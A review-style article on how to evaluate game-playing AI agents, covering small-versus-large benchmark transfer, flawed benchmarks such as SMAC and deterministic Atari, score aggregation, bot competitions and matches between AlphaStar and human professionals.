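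Obando-Ceron and Castro then tested the change on 60 full Atari games. The squared error with Adam, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, did much better than the original combination of the Huber loss and an older procedure, RMSProp. With RMSProp, though, the Huber loss tended to do better than the squared error. DQN's makers had evidently chosen well for RMSProp, but nobody had checked the choice again after Adam replaced it.

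This is close to what Volz and Naujoks recommend, which is using small tests to find changes worth trying at full scale. It is also a real case of two components whose effects don't simply add up. Obando-Ceron and Castro could measure such effects because the small tasks take little compute. Their results were inconclusive with 10 runs on each control task, so they did 100, which few laboratories would have the compute to do on Atari.

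The broad agreement between small and large problems on Rainbow's results is weaker evidence, because the researchers who ran the small tests already knew which six improvements to combine. "Revisiting Rainbow" acknowledges that revisiting a result is much easier than discovering it.

### Settings that suit only one amount of practice

A test can also be small because the agent gets little practice, even if the game is full-sized. In 2019, an algorithm called SimPLe beat Rainbow in a test that allowed only 100,000 actions in each Atari game. Rainbow's settings had come from tests with 200 million frames of play. Another team then kept the Rainbow algorithm but chose new settings for the short test. Rainbow now updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, and counted rewards over ten steps instead of three, and it beat SimPLe. The first result had evidently depended on the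 settings as well as the algorithms.

In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) investigated how common this problem is. They varied 12 kinds of setting for two agents on 26 Atari games, in about 108,000 training runs. Some runs lasted 100,000 actions and others lasted 10 million.

To measure consistency, they ranked the values of each setting by the agent's final performance and calculated how far the ranks moved between situations:

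score = (1/m) Σ (highest rank − lowest rank) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of values and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose three learning rates rank first, second and third after short training, and third, second and first after long training. Their ranks move by 2, 0 and 2 places, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If the order stays the same, the score is 0.

Good settings for one agent were mostly good for the other, which isn't surprising because both learn in a similar way. But the best settings for short training were mostly not the best for long training. One of the least consistent settings was a small constant in Adam that exists mainly to prevent numerical problems, and few researchers would think of retuning it. Settings carried over worst between games. In *Kangaroo* and *Gopher*, the ranking of batch sizes could be completely reversed.

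A small test with fixed settings may therefore favour whichever component suits those settings. Researchers can reduce this problem by tuning each version of the agent separately at each size, although this takes many more runs. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared only two lengths of training, so their results don't show whether the best settings change gradually as training gets longer. If they do, researchers could find the best settings for several short training runs and extrapolate to longer ones, as Jones did with computation.

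Jones also found that the small Hex networks did best when c, the constant in AlphaZero's search that weights the network's initial probabilities, was about 1/16. Earlier work had set it to 2. Jones couldn't tell whether the difference came from a change to the search method or some other peculiarity of the experiment.

### Learning rules discovered by machine

People usually write the rule that an agent learns by, such as TD(λ), but some researchers have a computer search for one instead. They can then directly test whether a rule found in small games also works in large ones by using it to train new agents there.

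*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searched through formulas for calculating an agent's error. Using only simple control tasks and grid worlds, the program rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the idea behind TD(λ). When it started from DQN's formula instead, it found two new formulas that also worked well on Atari games. These resembled methods recently invented to stop agents from overestimating the value of their actions, a problem the small tasks evidently shared with Atari.

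Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a neural network as the rule. In their method, many agents start from nothing in different environments and all learn by the same rule. The program then adjusts the rule to increase

E[G(θ_N)],

where θ_N stands for an agent's weights after N updates, G is the total reward that the agent then earns, and E is the average over environments and starting weights. The rule receives the agent's rewards, the probability of the action it chose and some of its predictions, but never what the agent sees. It can therefore train agents in games that look nothing like the ones it came from.

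The researchers found the rule in 15 toy environments of three kinds. Two kinds were grid worlds in which the agent collects objects. The third, based on an idea from bsuite, was a chain of steps in which only the first action matters and the reward arrives at the end. Agents that used the rule to learn Atari games did better than people on 14 of them. The rule beat A2C, a standard actor–critic method, on most of the toy environments, but did worse than A2C on Atari as a whole.

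More toy environments led to better results on Atari, and the chains helped especially. That fits the idea of a shared bottleneck, since Atari agents also have to connect an action with a reward that arrives much later. But to use the rule on the Atari games, Oh and colleagues still had to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand.

Five years later, some of the same researchers searched for a rule in much richer games. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, Disco57, discovered using 57 Atari games. The researchers tested it unchanged on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on *Crafter*, *NetHack* and *Sokoban*. Across these and other benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods. They also worked for agents with larger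 networks and more training data than any in the search.

The quality of the rules improved with the number, variety and complexity of the games. This suggests that toy environments are enough to find a rule that works, but richer ones help to find a rule that competes with the best. But the two projects aren't a controlled comparison, because the later one also used a different network for the rule and a great deal of computation. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which applies the same procedure to small generated environments, Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best rule. *GREMLIN* used about 225 million. Using the same number of steps for toy environments and Atari games would show more clearly how much the richness of the games matters.

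### Language models in small games

Language models may fail at a small game for reasons that have little to do with playing it. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six games: *Super Mario Bros.*, *Tetris*, *Sokoban*, *Candy Crush*, *2048* and the courtroom drama *Ace Attorney*. Excluding models that can't process images, 40% of runs without a harness did no better than random play. Scores so close to chance are little help in judging which model plans better.

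In the benchmark's harness, the perception module replaces the picture with text, such as "Box at (2,3)" in *Sokoban*, where the player pushes boxes to marked places. The memory module records recent positions and moves, and adds short notes on what went wrong. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play, and scores rose significantly in every game except *Super Mario Bros.* Some models did much better in *Sokoban* with the text descriptions, which suggests they could already plan better than their earlier scores indicated.

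These were models from 2025 or earlier, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later models see much better, as Claude Fable 5's run through *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone indicates, so the perception module would probably help them less. But a result from a game in which the model can't read the screen is still a poor guide to a task in which it receives text.

Memorisation can also distort results. In *Ace Attorney*, models whose output was closer to transcripts published by fans tended to score higher. When the researchers hid the names, reworded the text and made the models reason about the case, this correlation disappeared, and the new rankings agreed with separate judgements of how well the models reasoned. A score that depends on remembering the script wouldn't carry over to an unfamiliar case.

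*lmgame-Bench* also compares models' game scores with their scores on other tests. Scores in *Sokoban* and *Tetris* were most similar to those in mathematics and coding, while *Ace Attorney* scores were closer to those on language tests. This is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only 13 models and a generally strong model is likely to do well on all of these games and tests.

The training experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed how the models were trained and measured the effect. After reinforcement learning on *Sokoban* or *Tetris*, language models improved at other games, at Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and at WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These results don't establish how much such training would help with a far longer task.

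*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested whether the better of two training methods stays better as a game gets harder. It compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that encourages exploration, testing the trained models with more boxes in *Sokoban* and more mines in *MineSweeper*. Both got worse as the difficulty rose, but the exploration method stayed ahead at every level, leading by 10% in *Sokoban* and 5% in *MineSweeper* at the hardest. The ranking of the methods, which is what a team needs when choosing one, held on the harder games even though the scores didn't.

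Success on large problems doesn't guarantee success on small ones either. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested language models on two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, small enough for a computer to work out perfect play. In August 2026 it reported that leading models were still unreliable even at simple games of this kind. (GPT-6's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came a few weeks later, so newer models may do better.)

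One possible explanation is that small games can be less forgiving. The Gemini 4 agents that beat Minecraft could die hundreds of times and keep playing. In a short game against a perfect opponent, one bad move can lose the game. A model that often makes small mistakes could therefore fail at the short game but still finish a long one that lets it recover.

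## What a benchmark score leaves out

An agent can do well on every test in a benchmark and still have a weakness that loses it full games. The StarCraft II mini-games, for example, had no opponent that learned. One reason for such gaps is that designers can include only the challenges they have thought of. Volz and Naujoks couldn't offer a complete classification of the tasks in games, and they note that cognitive scientists haven't agreed on one for people either. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a paper about a popular test with a simulated hopping robot, argues that researchers still have to work out what their benchmarks represent.

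A test can also pose the right kind of challenge at too small a scale. On a small Connect-X board, for example, an agent can search every position, so it never has to decide which ones to ignore.

Benchmarks become less informative when researchers need a higher score to publish. Suppose 100 teams each try a change that has no real effect, and chance alone varies their scores with a standard deviation of about two points. The luckiest team will seem to have gained about five points. If journals accept only improvements, they will print that result and none of the others. Tuning causes a similar problem even when chance plays no part. To guard against this on Atari, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing an agent's settings on a few training games and then testing it on the rest. Researchers had done this from the start, but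 not consistently, and some had tuned their agents separately for each game.

Some aims are hard to score. A computer-controlled companion in a commercial game should behave believably, but a path-finding program may choose a route that no person would take. The 2K BotPrize, a contest in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament*, judged bots on believability, but Volz and Naujoks leave this aim out of their proposals because it is hard to measure automatically. Even an ordinary game score can be a poor substitute for what people care about. Machado and colleagues point out that in some Atari games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would consider the goal.

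### StarCraft battles won without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 small StarCraft II battles. A separate agent controls each soldier, sees only what is near that soldier and can't send messages to the other agents. Researchers used SMAC to test whether agents can cooperate when each has only part of the information.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) checked whether the agents needed that information by training agents that knew only their own identity number and how many steps had passed. Such an agent can't respond to anything that happens in the battle, so it can only follow a timetable, such as moving left at step 10 and attacking enemy number three at step 15. On some maps these agents won as often as agents with normal sight, and on others they did worse but still won many games. They failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14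 maps.

A timetable worked because the same soldiers started in the same places every time and the fights unfolded in nearly the same way. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this with a second experiment, in which they tried to predict a trained network's estimates of future reward from the step number alone. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5 to 10% of the average estimate. A high score on SMAC showed that an algorithm could discover useful tactics, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, but it was poor evidence that the agents could adapt or cooperate under uncertainty.

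The redesigned test, SMACv2, randomizes the soldiers and their starting positions in each battle. It also gives each type of soldier its own sight and attack ranges, which were the same for all types in SMAC. The timetable agents now failed on every map. Ordinary algorithms won about half their games when the sides were equal and very few when their 20 soldiers faced 23.

Ellis and colleagues also made a harder version in which only the first agent to see an enemy can keep seeing it. The others have to work out what to attack from that agent's behaviour. The two algorithms tested, QMIX and MAPPO, came close to solving some of these battles when every agent could see the enemies, but struggled to do even modestly well when only one could.

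### Memorised moves in Atari games

Atari games had a similar flaw. The original console had no source of random numbers, and every game in the Arcade Learning Environment started in the same state, so the same sequence of actions almost always led to the same result.

A program called the Brute exploits this. It records the sequences of actions it has tried, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. It never learns what to do in a situation it hasn't already met. In a study that predates the Machado paper, it still outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

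Machado and colleagues' solution was *sticky actions*. At each step, the game either carries out the agent's new choice or repeats the previous action, and they set the chance of a repeat at 25%. A new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one step late in about 19% and two steps late in about 5%. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to a short delay, but a memorised sequence with 100 changes of action has about one chance in three trillion of running exactly as planned.

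The table compares the Brute with the learning algorithm DQN, after 50 million frames of play.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

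The Brute led on two games when they had no randomness, but on none after randomness was added, while DQN's scores barely changed. DQN had evidently learned more than a fixed sequence of actions, but nobody could have known this from the original scores.

Other kinds of randomness work less well. If only the starting position varies, the rest of the game is predictable and a program like the Brute can still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can be too harsh. In *Q\*bert*, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single random hop can send it over the edge. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can choose to stand still early enough that it will probably stop in time.

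Researchers exposed the flaw in both SMAC and the Atari games by testing an agent that should have failed. Testing such an agent is a useful check on any new benchmark. For example, an agent without memory should do badly on a benchmark meant to test memory.

### How the average can choose the winner

Even with sound tests, researchers have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose two agents take three tests:

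| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean | Tests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| Agent B | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 2 |

A has the higher mean, but B wins more tests. A's lead also depends on each test's scoring scale and how much each test counts. If the first test awarded a tenth as many points for the same play, A would average 10 and B would average 15. With the original scores, A has the higher weighted average whenever the first test gets more than a sixth of the total weight.

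Some competitions avoid the problem of units by using ranks. The General Video Game AI competition awards points for each game as in Formula 1 racing, where the first five places earn 25, 18, 15, 12 and 10. Under this system, A would get 61 points and B would get 68. Now suppose three new agents enter, and all finish between A and B on the first test but behind both on the others. B drops to fifth place on the first test and ends with 60 points. A now wins, although neither agent has played differently. Volz and Naujoks therefore recommend that benchmarks use absolute measures chosen to suit the intended use. A studio that needs an opponent for a game like the first test should prefer A, while one that needs reasonable play in all three games might prefer B.

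*Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) discusses a way of choosing weights that doesn't favour any one agent. It sets up a contest in which one side picks the agents and the other picks the weights that make the best agent's score as low as possible. In the example, dividing each score by the best score on that test gives A scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and B scores of 0.5, 1 and 1. With equal weights, B leads by 0.83 to 0.67. The contest puts half the weight on the first test, so the agents tie at 0.75, which seems a fair description of two agents with different strengths.

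An average also gives no indication of whether the individual tests are any good. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates an ability θ for each agent, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each game. The probability that the agent succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. With a = 2, an agent whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time. If a is negative, stronger agents do worse on the game, so including it in an average score favors weaker agents.

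They found negative values for 4 of 41 Atari games and 6 of 154 game variants from the General Video Game AI competition. One was Atari *Tennis*, possibly because an agent that never serves avoids losing many points that it might lose by trying to play. They also proposed a measure of generality, which is high when an agent's results are consistent across games of the same difficulty. By this measure, an agent that succeeds at all the easy games and none of the hard ones is more general than one with the same average that fails at some easy games and succeeds at some hard ones. All these estimates depend on the agents and games sampled, so adding an agent can change them.

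### What Volz and Naujoks ask for

Volz and Naujoks set ten requirements for a benchmark.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Measurable results | A meaningful and clearly defined target |
| Meaningful conclusions | Help with a research question or a decision in the games industry |
| Interpretability | Information on how an agent behaves in different conditions, with random agents and average people for comparison |
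| General conclusions | Tests with different settings and sizes, and a statement of known limits |
| Reproducibility | The same results each time, or enough runs to average out chance |
| Robustness | Little effect from trivial changes, such as an object's colour |
| Comparability | No need for new experiments to compare two agents |
| Practicality | A reasonable cost on commonly available computers |
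| Disclosure of bias | A statement of any deliberate preference for certain problems |
| Attention to complexity | Clear information on how complex each agent is |

To isolate memory, researchers might test an agent on a maze where a sign at the entrance shows which exit is safe, a card-matching game, and a battle in which an enemy disappears from view. In each, they would vary how long the agent has to remember, describe what else makes the task hard, and measure how people and simple programs perform. If the agent gets worse at all three as the delay grows, while people don't, memory is the likely cause.

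Their reporting guidelines cover the problem, the solution and the measurement. A description of the problem includes the task, how and when the agent learns its score, what it can observe and do, and limits such as reaction time. It also lists any extra help, such as human replays or a simulator for trying out moves.

The description of the solution covers the hardware and software, the computation used in training and play, the size of the model, and how hard it is to implement. It also covers what people built in, such as the strategies that AlphaStar's makers extracted from human games. Two agents with the same score may differ greatly on these points, which would matter to a studio with a small budget.

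Researchers should report who the opponents were, how many runs they made, how much the results varied and how they combined them. They should also report what kind of variety the test contained. Playing the same map many times averages out luck, but only new maps or games test whether the agent copes with unfamiliar situations.

These guidelines would have made SMAC's flaw easier to suspect, because a full description would have mentioned the fixed teams and starting positions. Researchers still needed an experiment to show how much the agents relied on them. Volz and Naujoks call the guidelines a starting point and say researchers need to try them on several games.

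### How many runs a ranking needs

Reproducibility and practicality can conflict. Two runs of the same learning algorithm can produce very different results because they start with different random numbers. Jordan and colleagues investigated how many runs researchers need to rank algorithms reliably. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic small problems, for a total of about 37 million runs. This gave them a very good estimate of the true ranking, so they could draw small samples from the runs and see how often a researcher with less data would be misled.

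With fewer than about 100 runs of each algorithm on each problem, the usual margins of error were often too narrow to trust. Even at 100 runs, they spanned about 0.15 on a scale where scores generally fell between 0 and 1. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more if no algorithm was clearly ahead and the weights came from the contest described above. Many highly cited papers had used one to five runs.

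Running this many tests is impractical on large games. At five days per run, testing Rainbow 100 times on each of 57 Atari games would take one processor about 78 years. Larger differences take fewer runs to detect. Ellis and colleagues trained each algorithm only three times on SMACv2. Three runs are too few to separate two similar algorithms, but they are more convincing for the timetable agents, which failed on every map.

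Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely less on rankings and run more controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Of 144 experimental papers on reinforcement learning at a major 2022 conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and only 35% included such an experiment.

Their own example uses a small grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 placed 10 steps from the start and a reward of 10 placed 17 steps from it. They compared two ways of making an agent explore. One gives a bonus of β/√n for an action the agent has already taken n times in the same place, where β sets the size of the bonus. The other starts new attempts from places the agent has rarely visited. They measured how close the agent's predictions came to the best achievable values everywhere in the grid. Starting from rarely visited places improved the policy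 over a larger area. Surprisingly, no method came close to the best values. This failure could have gone unnoticed if they had measured only the reward from the usual starting point.

This partly supports Volz and Naujoks's case for small problems, since a grid is enough to learn something about why a method works. It also weakens the idea of choosing components by leaderboard rank, because a rank may be due to chance.

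### Predicting success from abilities

An average score is little help in predicting which new tasks a system will manage. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks and language models on the same 18 scales. For a question, the scales rate what it demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's minds. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

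A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability is too low, even though its third is far higher than the question requires.

The ratings showed that some benchmarks didn't measure what their names suggest. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required many other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time had questions of nearly the same difficulty, so they could hardly distinguish between good and very good models. Other questions were hard only because they were long. If a model gets 90% of simple sums right, it will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time.

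Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program for each of 15 language models to predict, from the ratings, which questions the model would answer correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, and so would using the model's average score as the predicted chance of success for every question. The program reached 84% on questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict this from the questions' text matched the program on familiar tasks but reached only 69% on new benchmarks.

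These are this section's best figures for predicting results beyond the original test, but they come from written questions, not games. The scales leave out navigation, and few of the questions reach level 5. The predictions also became less accurate for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, accuracy fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on new benchmarks. Using the method on StarCraft II would require new scales, such as for reacting quickly or adapting to an opponent.

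### GameWorld

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to language models that play from screenshots. It has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including *Minesweeper*, *Pac-Man* and a copy of *Minecraft*. The game pauses while the model computes its next action. The software reads results directly from the game's internal data, so no person or second AI model has to judge them from the screen.

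Each task has a target and a limit of 100 actions. The benchmark records both whether the agent reached the target and how far it got:

progress = (best score − starting score) / (target − starting score),

with a maximum of 100%. An agent that collects 12 of 20 coins has made 60% progress but hasn't succeeded. The table gives the best AI result and those of two human players, a novice and someone who had practised.

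| Player | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.9% | 21.2% |
| Novice human | 64.1% | 55.3% |
| Practised human | 82.6% | 77.1% |

The AI results include older models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they don't show what the best models can do in December 2026. The human figures are also weak evidence, since each comes from a single computer science student. But comparing the progress and success figures shows that the models often started a task well and then failed to finish it, which neither figure alone would have revealed.

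Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of two Qwen models, using two kinds of controls, to see how much chance affected the scores. Average progress typically varied by about one point between runs. If other models vary as much, Gemini's lead of 1.3 points over GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark also has a version in which the game keeps running while the model thinks, which puts slow models at a disadvantage. The larger Qwen model took more than six seconds per step in this version. Scores from this version aren't comparable with scores from the one that pauses, because the agent plays for longer with the same number of actions.

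Finally, Ouyang and colleagues sorted the games into five levels by the main ability each one demands. The agents did best on games of rules and strategy, such as *2048*, and on games of fast reactions. They did worst on open-ended games and, surprisingly, on the level for basic control and timing, which has simple games such as *Breakout*. Each of these two levels contains only three games, so one unusual game could greatly change the average. The games at the basic level also require the agent to see where things are, not just act at the right moment. To separate the two abilities, researchers could give the model the positions as text, as *lmgame-Bench* does, and see whether its timing improves.

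## What competitions and matches against humans add

In most benchmarks, the tasks stay the same whatever an agent does. In a competition, an agent often plays against programs that other people have written to win. A strong human opponent can notice a weakness during a game and exploit it.

### Full games under real limits

The AIIDE StarCraft competition, named after a conference on AI and digital entertainment, has run since 2010. Bots play full games of the original StarCraft against each other, with the enemy's part of the map hidden. *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition* (Churchill and Kelly, 2019) describes a typical year. Fourteen bots played 9,090 games in about a week, roughly 100 for each pair, and the organisers ranked them by the percentage of games won.

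Locutus came first with 90.2%, just ahead of PurpleWave with 88.9%. Both rely mainly on hand-written rules. For example, Locutus has a rule to build a unit that can detect invisible enemies once the opponent has the technology to hide. AlphaStar had no such rule to help it against the invisible Lurkers. In 2018 a hand-coded bot from Samsung had finished ahead of a machine-learning entry from Facebook, according to MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout*.

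Money is probably one reason hand-written rules did so well. Churchill and Kelly compare their university's annual budget of 369 million Canadian dollars with the 761 million that DeepMind lost in 2018, and say it is impossible to catch up with that scale.

Competitions also test practical matters that a paper about an algorithm can ignore. A bot that exceeds the time limit for its decisions loses the game. In 2021 the runner-up, BananaBrain, lost 274 games, and the results page of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition lists 97 timeouts for it. If each timeout cost BananaBrain a game, slow computation caused more than a third of its losses. (It would have come second even if it had won all 97, because Stardust won 95.6% of its games.)

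The bots can save files between games and learn from them, so their opponents can change how they play during the event. In 2022 a bot called Steamhammer tried 65 openings in 200 games against BananaBrain and won only 12% of the games. Against the weaker UAlbertaBot it played one defensive opening 200 times and won 96%. In 2023 Steamhammer led a bot called McRave until McRave adapted and overtook it, and late in the tournament Steamhammer found an effective response. The two finished fourth and fifth, with 50.1% and 49.8% of their games won.

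*Tournament history*, a list of Steamhammer's results, shows that 11 bots took part in October 2025, down from 28 in 2017. Steamhammer's programmer submitted a new version for the 2026 event. *Steamhammer* (Scott, 2026) notes that the new version has a lower rating than the previous one when it picks its race at random, although it plays better. The other bots had improved rapidly in recent months, and Scott suspects this is because their programmers now use AI to write code. A test against last year's bots would have shown whether Steamhammer had improved, but not that its rivals had improved more.

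### Unseen games, chess and Pokémon

StarCraft programmers can spend years preparing for one game. The General Video Game AI competition prevents this by using unseen games. Even its best agents won only about half of the games they faced. YOLOBOT, which won several rounds, chose its method according to the game. It used a search that follows the most promising line of play first when the same action always had the same result, and Monte Carlo tree search when chance played a part. YOLOBOT is a good example of what Volz and Naujoks hope for, because its makers used their knowledge of what each component was good at to combine them.

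Kaggle Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025, has language models play against each other. Its first chess exhibition was a knockout between eight models. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating Grok 4 in the final. But o3 never met Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reached the semi-finals. The winner of a knockout can depend on who meets whom, so Google promised in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* to base the permanent ranking on games between every pair of models.

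According to Chessdom, the models received the position as text and had no tools, and nothing checked their moves. To win, a model therefore had to track the pieces and produce legal moves as well as choose good ones. A 4–0 score doesn't show which of these the loser failed at.

Google later added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena. In Werewolf, villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf in January 2026, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. The leaderboard also lists each model's average cost per game.

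The PokéAgent Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, had two contests. In one, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other without knowing everything about the opposing team. In the other, they tried to finish part of a Pokémon role-playing game as fast as possible. More than 100 teams took part. *The PokéAgent Challenge* (Karten and colleagues, 2026) reports large gaps between general language models, agents trained specially for Pokémon, and the best human players. It also reports that skill in battles had almost no relation to scores on standard language model tests. If that holds for newer models, those tests are a poor way to choose a model for competitive games with hidden information.

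### Why a ranking explains little

Suppose four bots enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament. One always plays rock, one always plays paper and two always play scissors. Each bot plays every other bot once, and a draw counts as half a win. The rock bot comes first because it beats both scissors bots. If a second paper bot replaces one of the scissors bots, the rock bot comes last.

| Bot | Score with two scissors bots | Score with two paper bots |
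|---|---|---|
| Rock | 67% | 33% |
| Paper | 33% | 50% |
| Scissors | 50% | 67% |

A competition's ranking can depend on which bots enter, even if none of them changes how it plays. Churchill and Kelly explain that in StarCraft, an early attack beats a player who expands quickly, expanding beats building defences, and defences beat the early attack. In the 2017 AIIDE competition, they found a cycle that ran through all of the top ten bots. The winner beat the runner-up, which beat the tenth-placed bot, and so on until the seventh-placed bot beat the winner. They found no real cycles in 2019, so the problem doesn't affect every competition.

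The choice of maps matters too. In 2023 BananaBrain won the competition with 84.5% of its games, ahead of Stardust with 83.4%. But *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot* shows that BananaBrain won only 48% of its games against Stardust, with 86% on one map and 14% on another. Each of those two map figures comes from about 29 games, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a large difference. With different maps, Stardust could easily have finished ahead of BananaBrain.

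Rating systems designed to improve on a simple win rate may not do so. The organisers of a 2025 competition in a planet-conquest game planned to use TrueSkill, which also estimates how uncertain each rating is. According to planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025*, its ratings were unstable and often didn't match the agents' results against each other. The organisers went back to average win rates, with random pairings and game settings, according to planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*.

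Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy for the problem of duplicate entrants in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Their method, *Nash averaging*, imagines a contest in which two people each secretly choose a bot, and the bots then play. Each person looks for a mixture of choices that no other choice can beat on average. The method uses this mixture to decide how much each opponent counts:

rating of bot *i* = Σⱼ pⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

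where pⱼ is the share of bot *j* in the mixture. In a simple version, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* beats *j*, −1 if it loses and 0 if they draw. If several mixtures would do, the method takes the most even one.

With one rock bot, one paper bot and two scissors bots, the rock and paper bots each get a share of one third, and the scissors bots get one sixth each. The rock bot's rating is then −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0. The other bots are also rated 0, so all four tie. Adding another scissors bot would divide the scissors share among three and leave the ratings unchanged.

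However, the method can be too sensitive to small differences. If one bot beats every other bot even slightly more than half the time, it gets the whole share, and everyone's rating depends only on their results against that bot. In 2023 this would have put Stardust first, because it had a winning record against every opponent. But if BananaBrain had won about seven more of its 290 games against Stardust, which could easily happen by chance, the whole share would have gone to BananaBrain.

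Neither method tells a researcher why Stardust is good. Finding that out would take ablations.

### What a few games against a champion can establish

In 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat an early version of Deep Blue 4–2. In 1997 Deep Blue won the second match 3½–2½. Six games with such a close score are weak evidence about which player was stronger, but they showed for the first time that a computer could win a match against the champion under tournament rules.

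A match can also teach people something about the game. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon played more than a hundred games of backgammon against leading players, and its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts that TD-Gammon played certain opening rolls more safely than experts did at the time. Later computer analysis supported the safer play, which is now standard for three of those rolls.

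AlphaStar played its first matches against professionals in December 2018. It beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0 and, a week later, Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on one map. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played Zerg. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) points out that the two players also faced a different AlphaStar agent in every game. A player who found a weakness in one agent therefore couldn't exploit that agent again in the next game.

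These agents could see all the visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera, as people do. After seven days of training, it was rated above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale, far higher than either professional. MaNa beat this version in a live match on the day of the announcement.

MaNa won by harassing AlphaStar's base with a few soldiers in a flying transport. AlphaStar repeatedly brought its main army back to deal with them, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army. AlphaStar could control soldiers extremely well and run an economy, but it also needed to decide how many soldiers to send home and what to build against the transport. A mini-game that tests only fighting or only mining doesn't test these decisions.

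Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The camera may have made the game too complicated for the agent, the agent may have needed more training, or the earlier agents may have had similar flaws that nobody had time to find. Korzekwa thinks the first two mattered most. The agent had trained for only as long as those that beat TLO, and in DeepMind's tests those agents lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa. But the third explanation is hard to rule out with one game. The internal rating couldn't rule it out either, because it came from games between DeepMind's agents, and perhaps none of them harassed its opponents as MaNa did.

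### Anonymous games on the ladder

In 2019 DeepMind tested AlphaStar again, this time with a camera in every game and stricter limits on its speed. It played on the European server against people who had agreed to take part but didn't know which opponent was AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues tested three versions: one trained only to imitate people, one after 27 days in the league, and the final version after 44 days. They stopped testing the middle version after 60 games, while its rating was still rising, because it had lost its anonymity after 50. Korzekwa writes that one clue that helped players recognise AlphaStar was that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that people use to select groups of units.

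To rate the final version, Vinyals and colleagues used Blizzard's formula for the chance that a player rated r beats one rated rᵢ, which is approximately

Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568),

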